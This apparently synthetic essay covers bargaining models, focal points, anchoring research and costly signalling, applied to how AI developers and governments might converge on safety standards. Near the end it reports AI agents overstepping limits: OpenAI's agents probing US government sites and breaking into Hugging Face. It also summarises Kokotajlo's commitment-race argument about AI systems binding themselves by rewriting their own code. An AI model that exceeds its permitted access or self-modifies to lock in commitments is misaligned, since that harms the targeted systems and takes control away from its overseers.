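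Suppose five parties each want their own clause in a standard. A clause is worth 10 to the party that wants it and costs every party about 2. Starting from an empty text, a last proposer would need two allies for a majority, so it would include three clauses. Each member of this coalition would gain 4, and the other two parties would lose 6 each. In earlier rounds, the two parties that expect to be outvoted can limit their losses by supporting a text with only the last proposer's clause, which costs them 2 each instead of 6. The last proposer also prefers this text, since it would gain 8 instead of 4. These three parties are a majority, so this text becomes the result.

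Every party except the last proposer would have been better off if the talks had never taken place. Bernheim and colleagues also note in the 2004 version of their paper that giving more parties a chance to propose can make this worse. The last proposer has to share with two allies when there is a single round, but with no one once more than a bare majority of the parties can make proposals.

The last proposer's power depends on the parties knowing who will go last, but they don't need to know it long in advance. If the order is random, nobody proposes twice in a row, and everyone learns the remaining order with three rounds to go, the last proposer dictates the result more than three quarters of the time. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that keeping the procedure uncertain might reduce this power, but they don't test this. Their result reverses when there is a Condorcet winner, such as the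 median party's ideal on a single scale of strictness. That ideal wins whatever the last proposer wants, provided enough parties can make proposals.

Both results apply to talks in which the parties can still replace a text after accepting it. In such talks, a chair who makes every proposal has the power, but if the right to propose rotates, the power goes to whoever proposes last. The first drafter is in a better position when acceptance ends the talks.

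### Dividing the gains under a closed rule

David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled bargaining among many parties in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989). A group divides a fixed sum, which can stand for the benefits of an agreement. A randomly chosen party drafts a division, and the others vote on it but cannot amend it. If it passes, the talks end. If it fails, a drafter is again chosen at random, but the delay makes the sum worth less.

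Suppose five parties are dividing a sum of 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, so an agreement in the next round is worth 90% of the same agreement now. Before anyone knows who will draft next, all five have the same prospects, so each can expect a fifth of the sum on average. A fifth in the next round is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 now, so a party accepts 0.18 and refuses anything less.

Under majority rule, the drafter needs two votes besides its own. It offers two parties 0.18 each, offers the other two nothing, and keeps 0.64. Under unanimity, it must offer all four parties 0.18 each, so it keeps only 0.28.

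| Votes needed, including the drafter's | Drafter keeps | What the others get |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.64 | two get 0.18, two get nothing |
| 4 of 5 | 0.46 | three get 0.18, one gets nothing |
| 5 of 5 | 0.28 | all four get 0.18 |

Under unanimity, the drafter gets 0.10 more than each of the others, which is exactly the value lost in one round of delay. If delay didn't reduce the value of an agreement, everyone would get 0.20 and it would make no difference who wrote the draft. Under majority rule, the drafter would still keep 0.60 in that case, because most of its advantage comes from being able to leave two parties out. If delay instead cut the value of an agreement in half, the drafter would keep 0.60 even under unanimity. Urgency can therefore restore much of what a drafter loses when everyone has to consent.

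The calculation assumes that parties ignore the past, so they treat a drafter who has just made a greedy offer like anyone else. Baranski and Morton (2020) note in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* that without this assumption, sufficiently patient parties could settle on any division.

### What amendments do

Under Baron and Ferejohn's open rule, a randomly chosen party other than the drafter can either put the draft to a vote or offer an amendment. If it offers an amendment, the parties choose between the two texts, and the winning text goes through the same procedure again.

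When three parties lose almost nothing by waiting, a drafter under a closed rule offers one ally a third and keeps two thirds. Under an open rule, the drafter has to offer that ally more, because the ally could replace the draft with its own text if it is picked at random. Let *y* be the share the drafter keeps and *V* the average value of having one's own text on the table. The drafter has to offer its ally *V*, so *y* = 1 − *V*.

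With probability 1/2, the ally moves next and calls the vote, so the drafter gets *y*. Otherwise the excluded party moves next and writes an amendment that keeps the ally and drops the drafter. The drafter is now the excluded party, with an even chance of reintroducing its own text, so its position is worth *V*/2. Therefore *V* = *y*/2 + *V*/4, which gives *V* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.6.

The drafter still keeps 60% if its text survives, but it now expects only 0.40, compared with 0.67 under the closed rule. A party that didn't know who would draft would expect 0.33, so amendments eliminate about four fifths of the drafter's advantage. The ally also expects 0.40. An excluded party expects 0.20 instead of nothing, but that is only half of what the ally expects, so everyone still has a reason to care about being in the first draft.

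Baranski and Morton summarise an experiment by Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) in which groups of five took longer to agree under an open rule than under a closed one. Under the open rule, they also chose equal splits more often and bare-majority coalitions less often. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but only 40 people took part.

### What happens in the laboratory

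Baranski and Morton pooled the published majority-rule experiments on this model up to 2018 in which all players had equal prospects. In a typical experiment, groups of three or five people played ten or more games for a few dollars each, under a closed rule and with new groups each time. The table shows what players demanded for themselves in first-round proposals after five games of practice.

| Players | Discount factor | Could they talk first? | Predicted share | Average demand |
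|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | No | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.8 | No | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1 | No | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.5 | No | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Proposers took more than an equal share, as the theory predicts, but without communication they took much less than the predicted amount. (The figure for seven players comes from a single study with 28 participants.) Other predictions were more accurate. About 62% of proposals gave a meaningful share to only a bare majority, and 85% of groups agreed in the first round. The discount factor had no reliable effect on what proposers asked for, which suggests they weren't doing the calculation in the model.

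Part of the reason may be that people use a simpler rule, which is to split equally within a bare majority. This rule gives the proposer a share of 0.50 in a group of three and 0.33 in a group of five, and the averages without communication are not far above those figures. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, proposers exploited their position when the procedure was easy to game, but when it was complicated, they tended to split the money evenly with one partner and give the third player nothing.

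Greedy proposers also had reason to fear revenge. In groups of three, when a proposal failed, the other two players offered the failed proposer 17% of the money in the next round, 15 percentage points less than they offered each other. On average, a failed proposer could expect 28% of the fund and each of the others 36%. Retaliation therefore made rejection less attractive to the proposer and more attractive to the voters. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because a proposer who gave one ally 36% would still have kept 64%.

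When players could exchange messages before the proposal, proposers' demands came closer to the prediction. This happened because proposers used the messages to play voters off against one another, and some voters explicitly asked for others to be left out. Real negotiators can talk too, so the experiments without communication probably understate what a drafter could get under majority rule. But the players were strangers dividing a few dollars. Governments and AI developers will meet again under their own names, which gives them more opportunity to punish a greedy drafter.

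### Consensus and voluntary signature

AI talks among governments and companies mostly run by consensus or voluntary signature, so results that assume majority rule overstate the drafter's power in them. Ali and colleagues' results on bundling and transfers explicitly require a voting rule that gives nobody a veto, and the last proposer in Bernheim and colleagues' model wins by making parties it can outvote worse off. In the Baron-Ferejohn example, moving from majority rule to unanimity cuts the drafter's share by more than half.

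Suppose three parties have ideal standards of 20, 40 and 80 on the strictness scale, and the default is 10. They will accept standards up to 30, 70 and 100 respectively. A drafter who wants 90 can get 70 if two votes are enough, but only 30 if all three parties must agree. A drafter who wants 20 gets 20 under either rule. Requiring consensus therefore limits a drafter who wants strict rules much more than one who wants weak rules, at least when the default is weak.

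When signatures are voluntary, the ambitious drafter can still write 70 and accept that the party at 20 won't sign. That party then avoids the burden it would bear if the others could outvote it. The majority-rule results are more relevant to statutes, which bind companies whether or not they agree.

Requiring everyone's consent also has drawbacks for the parties. In experiments by Miller and Vanberg (2013), also summarised by Baranski and Morton, groups of three took longer to agree under unanimity than under majority rule. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) varied what each player would receive if bargaining broke down. Under unanimity, proposers offered more to players with better fallbacks. Under majority rule, players with worse fallbacks were more likely to be included, presumably because they would accept less. A developer that would do well without an agreement can therefore expect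 a better offer in a consensus negotiation, while under majority rule the drafter might leave it out.

Consensus can also protect a first draft after the parties adopt it. Suppose the three parties accept a standard of 20 and can revise it later only by consensus. The parties at 40 and 80 would like something stricter, but the party at 20 already has its ideal and will refuse any change. If the first text had set the standard at 30, the party at 20 would block anything stricter, and the other two would block lowering it to 20. The drafter had only a narrow range to choose from, but its choice could last until the parties' preferences or the revision rule changed.

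## Can a first draft become the agreement that everyone expects?

A first draft can become the expected agreement if each party thinks the others will work from it, even if the drafter has no control over the procedure. In the earlier models, drafters and agenda setters gained because the others could only accept or refuse, or because a chair chose the order of votes. When nobody has to accept a draft and anyone can write another, the first draft has an advantage only if it changes what the parties expect of one another.

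The economist Thomas Schelling described such expectations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon was a focal point because people expected the other person to think of it and to expect the same of them, even though it is no better for a meeting than one o'clock.

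Some focal points depend only on how the options are labelled. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) points out that Schelling also considered focal points that come from the payoffs, from communication before the choice, or from precedent. A first draft works mainly through communication, so it matters whether each party knows that the others have seen it. If a developer sends its text privately to two competitors, neither can tell whether the other is working from it, as they could if the developer published it.

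### Two drafts and no chair

Suppose parties A and B must each build their testing programme around draft X, which A prefers, or draft Y, which B prefers. A common standard is useful only if they choose the same draft.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | both get 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

This is the same kind of game as the earlier one about reporting formats. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses these payoffs for Bach or Stravinsky, a textbook case in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

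If A and B choose at the same time with nothing to guide them, they choose at random, as in the mixed equilibrium worked out for the reporting formats. Each picks its own draft with probability 3/5, so they match 48% of the time and each has an expected payoff of 1.2.

Now suppose A publishes X before B has written anything, and B expects A to stick with it. B gets 2 by accepting X and nothing by holding out for Y, so it accepts, and A gets 3. B would have preferred to go first, but it still does better than the 1.2 it could expect if neither went first.

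In this example, whether anyone writes a first draft matters more than who writes it. If both parties could see a coin toss and agreed to follow it, each would get 2.5 on average. A gets only half a point more than that when its own draft is chosen. The other 1.3 points of its improvement over guessing come from having a common text.

Accepting X is better for B if it thinks A is more than 60% likely to stick with X. Without a draft, B expects A to choose X exactly 60% of the time, so in theory even a slight additional reason to expect X is enough. B also has some reason to believe A's draft, because A would gain nothing by publishing X and then using Y. But if B publishes Y on the same morning, the two announcements are equally believable, and neither party knows which one to follow.

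The default still limits what a focal draft can achieve. If B could get 2.5 from having no common standard, it would refuse X no matter how confident it was that A would use X.

### What makes one draft stand out

In international politics, the strongest party often decides which draft the others expect to adopt. Krasner argues this in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which covers broadcasting, radio frequency allocation, telecommunications and remote sensing. He found that states mostly disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to adopt, meaning arrangements in which no state could do better without another doing worse. He explains the outcomes by the states' interests and relative power.

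In the two-draft game, a powerful party could insist on moving first or exclude a rival whose draft it dislikes. It could also change the payoffs. If A can reduce B's payoff from adopting Y by 1.5 points, for instance by restricting B's access to A's market or computing power, Y is worth only 1.5 to B. Both parties then prefer X, and A hardly needs to publish first.

Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast (1993), in *Ideas, Interests, and Institutions*, give institutions a larger role, arguing that they can construct a focal point where none existed. They studied how the European Community built its internal market. Member states could have opened their markets to one another in many ways, most of which would have left them better off than no agreement. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not ban a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, for having too little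 alcohol. The ruling's general principle was that a product lawfully sold in one member state should normally be allowed in the others. Garrett and Weingast argue that the ruling made this principle, known as mutual recognition, a focal point for the single market programme of the mid-1980s.

Any agreement can look like the obvious one after the parties have reached it. The Cassis ruling came several years before the programme, so Garrett and Weingast can at least show that the principle was prominent beforehand. But large member states also wanted freer trade, which makes it hard to tell how much difference the ruling made. Garrett and Weingast expect ideas to matter most when the possible agreements divide the gains in similar ways and the parties have similar power. Krasner's explanation fits better when one party is much stronger or has much more to lose from the wrong draft.

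For AI standards, both accounts suggest that being first is rarely enough. A small government's text could become focal if a respected international body adopted it as the basis for talks, but on the government's own website it might be one of many. Negotiators would probably also converge more easily on a common limit like the one OpenAI has proposed than on forty pages of test procedures, because the limit is simpler.

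### Ten dollars can be enough to spoil a focal point

Crawford and colleagues tested how well focal points work when the parties prefer different outcomes. In one version, they asked people to imagine playing with a randomly matched student at the University of Chicago. Each had to go to either the Sears Tower, the city's most famous skyscraper, or the AT&T Building across the street. If both went to the same building, each would receive $100; otherwise, neither would get anything. In a second version, one player would get $110 for meeting at the AT&T Building and $100 for meeting at the Sears Tower, while the other player's payoffs were the reverse.

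They also ran a game for real money in university classes. Anonymous pairs chose between X and Y and earned $5 each if they matched. In the unequal version, one player earned $6 and the other $5, and the letter they matched on determined who earned more.

When payoffs were equal, people often coordinated on the more prominent label. Crawford and colleagues found that even a tiny difference in payoffs made the labels much less effective and mismatches common. If players in the unequal skyscraper game ignored the labels and followed the mixed equilibrium, they would match about 50% of the time. If they all chose the famous name, they would match every time and lose at most $10 each.

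*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) reports that when payoffs were equal, people were more likely to coordinate on the prominent label if more money was at stake. When payoffs were unequal, larger stakes made no difference, and players matched about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts. The importance of AI safety therefore may not be enough to make developers converge on a text that burdens some of them more than others.

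Both studies consider level-*k* thinking as one possible explanation. Each player assumes the other reasons one step less than it does. A player who thinks the other is choosing at random picks its own favourite, and a player who expects the other to do that gives way. If both players reason the same number of steps, they either both insist or both give way, so they mismatch.

A published draft should be more powerful than a famous building because it proposes terms as well as attracting attention. The players in these games could not talk, and neither could go first. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on prominence alone, such as the first text's reputation or news coverage. We can learn less from them about a drafter who can ask the others whether they will accept its text and wait for an answer.

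### Different ideas of a fair text

Parties might still converge on a draft if they agreed that it was fair. In the game with payoffs of 3 and 2, a fair coin toss is the natural solution because A's position mirrors B's. Stastny and colleagues show that every impartial rule for weighing the two parties' payoffs selects it. When the positions don't mirror each other, reasonable rules can select different agreements.

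Suppose draft X gives a large developer a payoff of 4 and a small developer a payoff of 1, while draft Y gives each of them 2. If they choose different drafts, both still get nothing.

| | Large developer | Small developer | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft X** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Draft Y** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Fair coin toss** | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

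A party that wants the greatest total benefit prefers X, while one that wants to help whoever does worst prefers Y. The bargaining rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash favors the coin toss, which has the highest product of payoffs. All three rules treat the parties impartially, so each developer can in good faith think the other's preferred text is unfair.

Fairness can at least rule out some drafts. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two parties choosing between an outcome that gives them 15 and 10 and one that gives them 1 and 11. Both are efficient, but nobody applying an impartial rule would choose the second, which has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the party that does worst. A drafter that wants its text to become focal should therefore be able to defend it with a principle that the others already accept, though several drafts may pass that test.

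Stastny and colleagues trained simple AI agents separately and then had them play repeated games together. Some agents aimed for the highest total payoff and others put weight on equality. Agents with the same principle cooperated slightly less well than agents trained together, but cooperation fell sharply when their principles differed. In one game, agents punished some of a partner's attempts at a fair outcome as cheating. Human negotiators could make a similar mistake by reading bad intentions into a rival's draft that only reflects a different idea of fairness.

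Agents that could switch between principles did much better, as long as they shared at least one acceptable principle with their partner. But a partner that accepted only one principle could exploit their flexibility and always get that principle. A government that says it would accept several approaches to testing makes agreement more likely, but it also makes the agreement less likely to follow its preferred approach. The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, which people negotiating over AI usually don't, so real disagreements about fairness may be harder to recognise.

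### Racing to commit

If the first party to commit gets its preferred draft, both parties have a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is mainly about advanced AI systems that could bind themselves by changing their own code. It considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, and so give in to any commitment they learn about if resisting would be worse for them. Such agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing before the others do. Two agents can then bind themselves without knowing about each other's commitments, like two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

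Kokotajlo's example combines this race with a disagreement about fairness. Two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands too much. One defines a fair share by Nash's solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have gained.

Two parties can each commit to a recognised standard of fairness and still be unable to agree. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of benefit, but B can use no more than 5. Nash's solution gives 5 to each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, or about 6.7 and 3.3. If A has committed to refusing anything below 6.7 and B to refusing anything below 5, they can't agree, because they would need 11.7 units and have only 10.

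A race doesn't always leave the parties worse off. In the game between drafts X and Y, suppose each party decides whether to bind itself to its own draft before it knows what the other has done. If both do, they get 0. If only one does, it gets 3 and the other accepts 2. If neither does, they are left guessing, which is worth 1.2 to each. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits 47% of the time. Both commit 22% of the time, but each party's expected value is still 1.58, compared with 1.2 from guessing.

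If the parties would otherwise have settled the matter with a fair coin toss, which gives each an expected value of 2.5, they commit less often, about 20% of the time, and their expected value falls to 2.4. The option to commit early therefore helps parties that have no other way to coordinate and hurts those that have one.

A 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed a way for superintelligent systems to avoid the problem. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might still stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster. Kokotajlo himself wrote that he was not certain the problem was a big one.

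Governments and companies can rarely bind themselves as tightly as a machine that rewrites its own code. A ministry can withdraw a draft, usually with some embarrassment. This weakens the draft as an opening move, because the other parties can hope the ministry will give way, but it also makes a conflict between drafts easier to resolve. A statute is harder to undo. If two governments each pass their own testing rules to gain an advantage in later talks, neither may be able to accept the other's definitions without going back to its legislature.

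### First offers in price negotiations

Most experimental evidence on going first comes from price negotiations, where an opening offer can influence the other side through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006), describe a demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

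Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler found a similar effect in negotiations in *First Offers as Anchors* (2001). Buyers and sellers both tended to get a better price when they made the first offer. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information inconsistent with the offer, such as its own target price.

In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They measured effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

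| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Value obtained by first movers compared with second movers | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Value obtained with ambitious compared with moderate first offers | 1.14 | 0.73 to 1.55 |
| Chance of a deal after an ambitious offer | −0.42 | −0.73 to −0.11 |
| Recipient's satisfaction after an ambitious offer | −0.40 | −0.53 to −0.26 |

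The first result means that first movers come out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations, according to IMD's *The start of the deal*, a summary for managers. Even that figure may be too high, because Petrowsky and colleagues found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Four methods of correcting for this gave estimates between −0.13 and 0.32, three of which were not distinguishable from zero. There is stronger evidence that an ambitious offer does better than a moderate one, although that effect also shrinks after correction.

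First offers and final prices were strongly correlated, at 0.62. This probably overstates the first offer's influence, because a seller with a valuable product or another buyer waiting tends to both ask for and get more.

The averages for value also leave out negotiations that ended without a deal. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School objects that this makes aggressive offers look better than they are, according to Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. He adds that people in experiments may be more eager to reach a deal than real negotiators. Leaving out failed negotiations matters a great deal for AI standards because, without an agreement, developers may keep releasing models without a common test.

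Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Each step up in the opening price raised the buyers' final counteroffers by about half a standard deviation, but buyers also thought a deal was less likely and their relationship with the seller was worse. In the second, 1,069 people negotiated several issues in the sale of a café, and each step up raised their counteroffers by 0.38 standard deviations.

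The experiments did not establish what causes the effect. Buyers who faced higher prices reported thinking less about the product's good points, the opposite of what a common explanation predicts. The results on anger were clearer. Higher offers made people angrier, and angrier people expected fewer deals.

### When moving first reveals too much

A party that makes the first offer also reveals something about itself to the other side. In a job negotiation, for example, a candidate and a recruiter may both want the candidate to work in the same city without knowing that they agree. If the candidate asks for that city first, the recruiter can pretend to prefer another one and "concede" the point in exchange for a lower salary.

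*The First-Mover Disadvantage* (2014), by David Loschelder and colleagues, reports two experiments on offers of this kind. The party that moved first had the usual advantage when its offer covered only issues on which the two sides had opposed interests, but it did worse when the offer revealed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issue. A later paper by Loschelder and colleagues, *The Information-Anchoring Model of First Offers*, combines the two effects. The opening number pulls the result towards the first mover, but the other side can exploit any information the offer reveals about the first mover's priorities.

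Yossi Maaravi and Aharon Levy (2017) examined another danger, that the first mover asks for too little. A seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would pay can open below the price the buyer was about to offer. On the strictness scale, a government might draft a standard of 40 because it thinks the developer will accept no more, when the developer would have accepted 70. The government's own draft then anchors the negotiation too low. A party that is very unsure of the others' limits may do better to let them draft first.

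These disadvantages don't seem to be the rule. In the multi-issue studies that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, first movers still did slightly better than second movers on average, though not reliably. Revealing a shared interest can also help when the main difficulty is finding any agreement at all. If a developer's first draft shows that it wants secure channels for reporting incidents, a government that wants them too could exploit this, or the two could settle that clause on the first day.

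### From one price to many clauses

Price experiments are weak evidence about AI standards partly because the advantage seems to shrink as issues are added. The negotiations in the meta-analysis had 1.6 issues on average and never more than eight. First movers had an advantage of 0.55 when there was one issue and 0.21 when there were three or more. The second estimate has a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.59, which includes zero, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Every result on failed negotiations came from a single-issue study.

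Much of a safety standard also consists of words. An anchor of $36 million pulls a counteroffer towards it along a scale of prices, but a definition of "serious incident" has no such scale. A number in a draft, such as 30 days of access before release, could work as an anchor. If a definition survives, it is more likely because the other parties don't notice its consequences or can't agree on a replacement, problems that two people haggling over a price don't face.

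The participants differ too. Of the 374 results, 366 came from laboratories, classrooms or written scenarios, and 357 came from one-time interactions, whereas governments and AI developers will meet again. They also have lawyers and technical staff who can take weeks over a text, and ministers or boards who must approve it. Orr and Guthrie found only partial support for the idea that experience and better information weaken anchoring, so expertise does not guarantee protection against it. But if delegations arrive with their red lines settled, as Ajey Lele argued about the AI summits, an opening text is less likely to change what they think is acceptable.

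These differences could make a first draft more or less influential than an opening price. Institutions may resist an anchor better than students do, but replacing a long text takes them far more work than naming another price. A two-person experiment also cannot measure how much influence a draft gains when twenty delegations each expect the other nineteen to use it. Negotiations that use a single negotiating text, which the parties criticise and a chair revises, are a much closer comparison.

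## What can public statements and actions reveal about intentions?

A public statement reveals little about a party's intentions if a party with different intentions would have said the same thing. An action reveals more if it carries a burden that only some parties would accept. This matters for shared standards because even a fair and well-known draft can fail. If a developer expects its rivals to sign a testing standard and then ignore it, it has little reason to accept the standard, even if it likes the text.

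### When costless statements inform

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and binds no one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still inform a listener whose interests are close enough to the speaker's.

Suppose a developer knows how strict a standard its next model needs, while the government knows only that every level from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The government wants the standard to match the need, and the developer wants it 10 points weaker. The developer can't credibly announce the exact number. If the government took its announcements at face value, a developer whose model needs 60 would announce 50. If the government expected this, it would add 10 to the announced number, and the developer would then have reason to subtract another 10.

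A vaguer statement can be informative. Suppose the developer says only whether its model needs "ordinary" or "strict" tests, and the government responds with 35 to "ordinary" and 85 to "strict". A developer whose model needs 70 would like 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. Developers below 70 therefore prefer to say "ordinary", and those above 70 prefer to say "strict". The government has no reason to respond differently, because 35 is the middle of the range from 0 to 70 and 85 is the middle of the range from 70 to 100.

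If the developer wanted a standard only 5 points weaker than the government did, it could credibly distinguish three levels. If it wanted one at least 25 points weaker, it would say "ordinary" regardless of the truth, so the government would learn nothing from its statement.

*Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives another reason to believe statements that carry no direct penalty for lying. A party that sounds keen to agree gets worse terms, but one that sounds indifferent risks the other side walking away. Suppose a government always negotiates with a developer that says it is keen, but on hard terms. It offers easy terms to a developer that says it isn't keen, but walks away half the time. A developer that badly wants a standard values it at 10 on easy terms, 7 on hard terms and 0 if talks fail. It does better to admit that it is keen and get 7 than to sound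 indifferent and get an expected 5. A developer that values the standard at only 4 on easy terms and 1 on hard terms does better to sound indifferent, which gives it an expected 2 instead of 1.

In both models, some parties would rather not make the statement that others make. General expressions of concern about AI safety are different, because nearly every developer gains from sounding responsible. According to Anews, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. They may well mean it, but a developer that didn't would also gain from saying it.

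### Signals that a reckless party would avoid

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government sinks costs when it spends something it cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a promise it would be punished for breaking, usually by voters. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, since a promise carries no penalty if nobody challenges it. But this also raises the risk of war once a challenge comes, because committed leaders find it hard to back down.

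Fearon's leaders want to show that they will fight, but a developer that asks its rivals to slow down has to show that it won't exploit their restraint. Andrew Kydd modelled this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, a trustworthy party would rather cooperate as long as the other does, while an untrustworthy one would take advantage. The trustworthy party can prove itself with a gesture that leaves it somewhat exposed. The gesture must be small enough to risk before trust exists, and large enough that an untrustworthy party wouldn't make it just to lull the other side. Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that included large unilateral cuts to Soviet forces.

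*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this literature to AI and described four kinds of costly signal. Its case study of language models treated OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-4 as a signal that was not very costly, and Anthropic's earlier decision to keep its chatbot off the market as a costly one. Developers have since tried something close to all four kinds.

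| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's example | Something similar in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Altman pledges to admit outside evaluators |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | Anthropic delays training a model |
| Instalment costs | Over time | Sustained verification of AI systems | Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
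| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover some later | Models that are easier to interpret | Anthropic moves staff to safety work |

### How far should a belief move?

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a rival is cautious rather than reckless. The rival then publishes a statement in favour of safety. If 95% of cautious rivals and 90% of reckless ones would publish it, the chance that this rival is cautious is now 95 / (95 + 90), or about 0.51.

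If the rival instead pauses its training, which 80% of cautious rivals but only 20% of reckless ones would do, the belief that it is cautious rises from 50% to 80%. The same method, Bayes' rule, also applies when the rival does nothing.

| What the rival does | Share of cautious rivals | Share of reckless rivals | New belief that it is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 95% | 90% | 0.51 |
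| Makes no statement | 5% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Pauses | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Does not pause | 20% | 80% | 0.20 |

Silence is more informative than the statement here, because few rivals of either type stay silent. So even if signing a declaration proves almost nothing about a rival, refusing to sign can be a reason for some doubt, unless the rival had another reason to refuse.

The size of the change in belief matters because cooperation usually requires a minimum of trust. Suppose the developer gets 10 if both it and its rival slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 6 if it keeps racing. If a cautious rival would also slow down and a reckless one would not, the developer should slow down only if it thinks the probability that its rival is cautious is above 0.6. The pause raises its estimate above this threshold, but the statement does not.

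A pause reveals less if reckless developers have their own reasons to pause. If 60% of them would pause, perhaps to please a regulator or repair a security hole, the belief rises only to 0.57, and the developer keeps racing. Rivals must also be able to check that the pause happened. Otherwise a reckless developer could announce a pause and continue training, so the announcement would reveal little more than the statement.

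A second pause would raise the belief from 0.80 to 0.94 if reckless rivals decided independently each time. But a rival that paused once for commercial reasons may pause again for the same reasons, in which case the second pause adds little evidence. All of these probabilities are illustrative, and there are too few frontier developers to estimate the real ones from past behaviour.

### A letter and two delays

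According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for preparations in case AI development needed to slow down. Anyone can check who signed a public letter, but signing requires little sacrifice, and preparing for a possible slowdown doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. As evidence about a company's intentions, the letter is similar to the statement in the example. It may have been more useful for coordination, since signatories could see that others were also willing to discuss a slowdown.

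A reputation for safety has commercial value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can spread good practices, but it gives even a company that doesn't care about safety a reason to adopt them. Mowshowitz adds that candidates might cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

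OpenAI's pause in September was a signal that required more sacrifice. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for safety and security work, and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews. Rivals could see the announcement but could not directly observe OpenAI's training runs. The company also had an obvious motive besides general caution. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) linked the pause to incidents in which the company's agents had probed US government sites. In July its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

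Even a reckless developer might pause if it could no longer control its own agents, so the pause is weaker evidence of caution than one made before anything went wrong. OpenAI's argument for common standards is also ambiguous, because both a cautious developer and one that only wanted to avoid falling behind would want rivals to pause too.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company acted to improve its security and the alignment of its models, not because of an incident. He calls six weeks very substantial, given that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining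 to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can observe when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security work is good enough. It continued to offer its existing products and released new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. A company might delay pretraining to look responsible before selling shares to the public, or because it already needed better security.

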